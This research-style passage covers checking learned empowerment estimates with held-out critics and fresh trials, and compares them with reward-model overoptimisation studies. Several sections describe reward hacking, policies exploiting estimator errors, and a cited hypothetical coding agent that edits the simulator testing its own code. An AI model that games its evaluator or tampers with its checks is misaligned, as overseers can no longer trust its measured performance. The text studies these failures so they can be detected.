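An experimenter can score the training critic on new trials by freezing it, running the current skills again and applying it to the new outcomes. For the immobile robot with sixteen useless skills, this alone would change the estimate from nearly 4 bits to a negative value.

A second critic needs its own trials, and the experimenter should split the data by whole episodes because consecutive moments in an episode look much alike. A critic that had memorised some of them would also do well on the rest. In *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, Lin, Sur and colleagues (2019) likewise split brain scans by person, training on 20 people and testing on 20 others.

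A held-out critic of a different type is most useful if its weaknesses differ from those of the training critic. In Song and Ermon's consistency tests, methods that model the data directly did badly when mutual information was low, while contrastive critics, which compare real pairs with shuffled ones, did badly when it was high. Agreement between the two types is therefore better evidence that the estimate is accurate than agreement between two contrastive critics.

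Disagreement between critics is harder to interpret. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* compared two critic architectures on data in which a single hidden variable linked the two sides. A critic that took the dot product of two learned summaries, much as SEE's does, needed summaries with considerably more than one dimension to capture all the information. A critic that passed the summaries through another small network needed only one dimension. With one-dimensional summaries, the two critics would have disagreed even though neither had memorised anything. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* treats a large difference between InfoNCE and SMILE estimates as a warning that could indicate either overfitting or high mutual information.

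Song and Ermon's independence test suggests a control that can be added to all of these with little extra effort. The experimenter gives each outcome the skill code from a different trial and trains a new critic on the scrambled pairs. Scrambling makes the true information zero, so any clearly positive estimate shows how much that critic can memorise from that amount of data.

### How new trials restore the lower bound

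Lin and colleagues use a variant of the Donsker–Varadhan formula:

I(X; Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − average of e^f over shuffled pairs + 1

The formula gives a valid lower bound for any critic f if its averages are exact. This guarantee fails on the training data because training chose f to score well on those particular pairs. If the experimenter freezes f and evaluates the formula on pairs not used in training, the result is a fair estimate of a valid lower bound. The estimate can still be too high by chance, but the error shrinks as the number of validation pairs grows.

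Lin and colleagues tested this on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian variables, with 300 samples. When the variables were unrelated, the ordinary estimator gave more than 3 nats, although the correct value was zero. The estimate was still positive when they stopped the estimator's training early.

The validated estimate is safer but not very sensitive. With the same 300 samples, it showed a statistically significant dependence only once the correlation between matching components reached 0.3, or about 1.4 bits in total. At a correlation of 0.2, it could not confirm any of the 0.6 bits of real information. An agent with half a bit of real control could fail such a check.

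The number of validation samples needed depends on the range of the critic's scores. For a critic with 10,000 parameters and scores between −1 and 1, Lin and colleagues calculate that 10,742 validation samples give an error of at most 0.1 nats with 95% confidence. An estimator scored on its own training data needs 18,756,256 samples for the corresponding guarantee. But with scores limited to this range, the estimate cannot exceed about 1.6 nats. If the scores can range from −5 to 5, the same guarantee requires about 21 million validation samples.

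A decoder for known skill codes takes far fewer trials to check, because its formula has no shuffled pairs. With sixteen skills and a decoder that gives each one a probability of at least 0.001, about 18,000 new trials guarantee an error of at most 0.1 bits with 95% confidence, even in the worst case. If scores vary between trials with a standard deviation of 1 bit, about 400 trials would usually be enough.

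If a formula isn't a lower bound on the true information, it can still overestimate that information on new trials. SEE's raw score without its normaliser would be just as inflated on new data. The same problem affects an assistant's reward for a person's influence when that reward is the difference between two learned scores. New trials would expose memorisation in either score, but the average difference could still exceed the true information. The designer can't solve this by drawing the person's actions at random, as a training program draws skill codes.

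### Which number to report

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* criticises Lin and colleagues' method because it provides no way to tell whether the critic has learned enough, so a low validated estimate may reflect a poor critic. In the paper's experiments, the estimate on test data was consistently too low. It rose at first, then collapsed as the critic overfitted. The paper therefore reports the training estimate at the point where the test estimate peaks.

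That is sensible for getting the best guess from a fixed dataset, but less suitable for detecting exploitation, where the danger is an estimate that is too high. When the true value was 8 bits, SMILE greatly overestimated it with large samples, even though the experimenters stopped training at the peak of the test estimate.

The paper also has a useful test of whether an estimate depends on the amount of data. The experimenter splits the data into two parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimates the information in each part. If the estimates change smoothly with the size of the parts, a straight line fitted to them can be extrapolated to give the value for unlimited data. If they curve sharply, the paper advises reporting that the estimation has failed. An experimenter could run the same test on trials from one frozen policy, but not on data collected while the policy was changing.

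### When the second critic shares the error

Choosing the best of 1,000 equally empowering states, with a typical estimation error of 0.3 bits, selects an average overestimate of 0.97 bits. A second network could give its own estimate for the chosen state. If its errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with the first network's errors, and both are normally distributed, then

second network's expected overestimate = ρ × first network's overestimate

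expected gap = (1 − ρ) × first network's overestimate

| Correlation ρ | Second network's overestimate (bits) | Visible gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the expected gap between the two networks' estimates is only a fifth of the first network's error. The gap would also be hard to see in a single search, because the second network's error varies around its expected value by about 0.18 bits. In about one search in seven, the second network would give the chosen state a higher estimate than the first did. Averaging over 20 independent searches would make the gap clear, but an experimenter would still need to know the correlation to work out the error from it.

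This calculation applies to networks that predict a state's empowerment without trying any skills there, such as two value networks. Both may overestimate empowerment at the same untested ledge, even if they trained on different episodes. But if a normalised decoder scores new outcomes of skills tried from the ledge, its expected score can't exceed the information those skills convey, even if it shares the training critic's mistakes.

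New trials therefore matter more than a new network. A second decoder is still useful, because the first may have missed some real control. If both give valid lower bounds and are tested on enough new trials, the higher bound is closer to the true value.

The experimenter should also run the trials in the states the agent visits. An average over all visited states could look accurate while hiding one badly overestimated state, and a potential policy tends to find such states.

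### How a check loses its value

A held-out critic stops being independent once someone uses it to choose what to keep. For example, a designer might save 20 versions of an agent during training and deploy the one with the highest held-out estimate. If all 20 have the same true empowerment and the estimates have random errors of 0.1 bits, the chosen version's estimate will be about 0.19 bits too high on average. The designer would need new trials to get a fair estimate. Lin and colleagues avoided a similar problem by choosing their network settings through cross-validation within the training half of the data, without using the validation half.

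Repeatedly adjusting the training until the held-out estimate looks good has the same effect, but more slowly. An agent might also influence the check directly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that manages a power grid and edits the simulator that tests its code. The paper argues that designers can usually fix a failure once they know about it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Its theorems concern extremely capable agents, and simple behaviour is safe under its assumptions. But even a less capable agent should not control the data that its held-out critic depends on.

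A held-out critic can also become outdated as the policy changes. In the earlier example of four skills that spread from two rooms to four, an outdated critic gives 0.5 bits when the true value is 2. If the training critic has kept up with the policy, the gap is 1.5 bits and looks like severe exploitation, although the agent has only learned something new. The experimenter can avoid this by training the held-out critic on recent trials and testing it on other trials from the same policy.

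Even an up-to-date check is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate will be later in training. Czyż and colleagues found that an accurate average can hide errors on individual pairs. The policy may learn to exploit these errors, so the experimenter should repeat the check throughout training.

A held-out critic cannot detect useless control, however much fresh data it has. In the hallway with seven working switches, only an external measure, such as how often the person reaches the intended room, would show that the doors were locked.

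### What happened with reward models

The nearest tested analogy is the training of language models with reward models. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers then train a language model to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from 90% of those labels.

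The researchers then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked both scores. In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

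If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A fall therefore indicates a more serious kind of error, such as the proxy failing on unfamiliar answers.

In this experiment, the gold score is the true value by definition, so it can't share the proxy's errors. The gold model therefore shouldn't be read as a successful held-out critic. The result shows that optimisation can make a proxy diverge from the true value, but not that another imperfect model would detect the divergence. The paper warns that its results might not carry over to real preferences because reward models' errors may be strongly correlated.

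The paper also considers regularly replacing the proxy with a newly trained one. If the formula for reinforcement learning holds in each round, splitting the same total distance into k rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k. The paper derived this mathematically and did not test it. Replacing the proxy helps with errors on unfamiliar answers but does not remove the ordinary selection of noise.

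Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with larger models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified model, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence from the original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

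In the experiments, the highest gold score grew with the amount of data roughly as this square root predicts, although for the smallest proxy a logarithm fitted about as well. Aouad and colleagues found the highest point by looking at the gold score. A designer who had only an imperfect held-out model to choose when to stop could not do this, and the experiments did not test how close such a designer would come to the highest score.

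The evidence on ensembles of reward models is more encouraging but limited. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation. The title of one of those papers, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in 2023, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", as one would expect if the members share some of their errors.

The proxy reward models stayed fixed during optimisation, whereas an empowerment critic usually keeps learning from the agent's new behaviour. Continued learning could correct errors before the policy exploits them, or create new ones as the critic memorises new data. The rise and fall seen with reward models may therefore not occur in the same form with empowerment.

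### The closest test on empowerment

Ji and colleagues' comparison of SEE's variants comes closest to a direct test. They tracked the learned estimate alongside external measures but reported neither a held-out estimate nor the true value.

It would help if the frozen critic also scored the episodes in the 128 new environments already used to measure behaviour. If its scores had a standard deviation of 1 bit, their average would have a standard error of about 0.09 bits.

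The variant that barely moved in Ant still had a high estimate. If that estimate fell sharply in the new episodes, it would point to memorisation, while a steady estimate would point to control that is real but useless.

### An experiment with a known answer

A fuller test needs a world small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, with a separate feature that could trigger each of the two faults. One possibility is a 10-by-10 grid where the agent can move in four directions, stand still or flip one of three switches. The switches work only from one corner. A screen in another corner shows random black and white pixels, visible only from that corner. The sensor registers the agent's position, the state of the switches and any visible pixels.

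There are 4,096 four-step action sequences, and position and switches together have 800 possible states, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could calculate empowerment exactly. The pixels can be left out because the agent's actions affect only whether they are visible.

| Place | True empowerment (bits) | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the grid | 5.4 | 41 |
| Corner with switches | 6.0 | 15 |
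| Corner with screen | 3.9 | 15 |

An agent that maximised exact empowerment would go to the switches, even though it could reach far more cells from the centre. If the decoder memorised the pixels, the estimate for the corner with the screen could be as high as 12 bits, the entropy of the action sequences. The agent's destination would therefore suggest which fault had occurred, and the exact empowerment values would confirm it.

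The experimenter would train agents with increasing numbers of policy updates for each new batch of trials, and repeat the series with smaller amounts of training data for the decoder. At each stage, a single graph would show the training estimate, the held-out estimate, the true information conveyed by the current behaviour and the number of different cells reached. The patterns to look for are these:

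| Explanation | Training estimate | Held-out estimate | True information | Cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful control | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Useless control | Rises | Rises | Rises | Does not rise |
| Memorisation | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise | Does not rise |
| Outdated held-out critic | Rises | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Shared error, no new trials | Rises | Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise |

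*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor choice of horizontal axis for comparing methods. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of the gold score against the proxy score. For empowerment, the equivalent would be to plot the other three quantities against the training estimate.

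The experimenter could also use the true values to calculate each critic's error in every state and measure how strongly the errors correlate. This would show whether a correlation of 0.8 is realistic, and whether separate data or a different architecture lowers it more. Three seeds, the number Ji and colleagues used for each variant, would probably be too few. If the gap averages 0.19 bits with a standard deviation of 0.18 bits between runs, the standard error is 0.10 bits with three runs and 0.04 bits with 20.

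Results from a grid may not carry over to continuous environments, so a second stage could use the distributions that Czyż and colleagues designed for testing estimators. Simulation can give the true information for these distributions to any desired accuracy. Czyż and colleagues also prove that replacing a fraction of the outcomes with noise unrelated to the input reduces the information by at least that fraction. An experimenter could replace the outcomes of 20% of an agent's actions with such noise and check that the estimate falls by at least 20%, without knowing its correct value.

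To test human empowerment, the grid would need a simulated person whose habits change in response to the assistant. Otherwise, a fixed model of that person would never become outdated.
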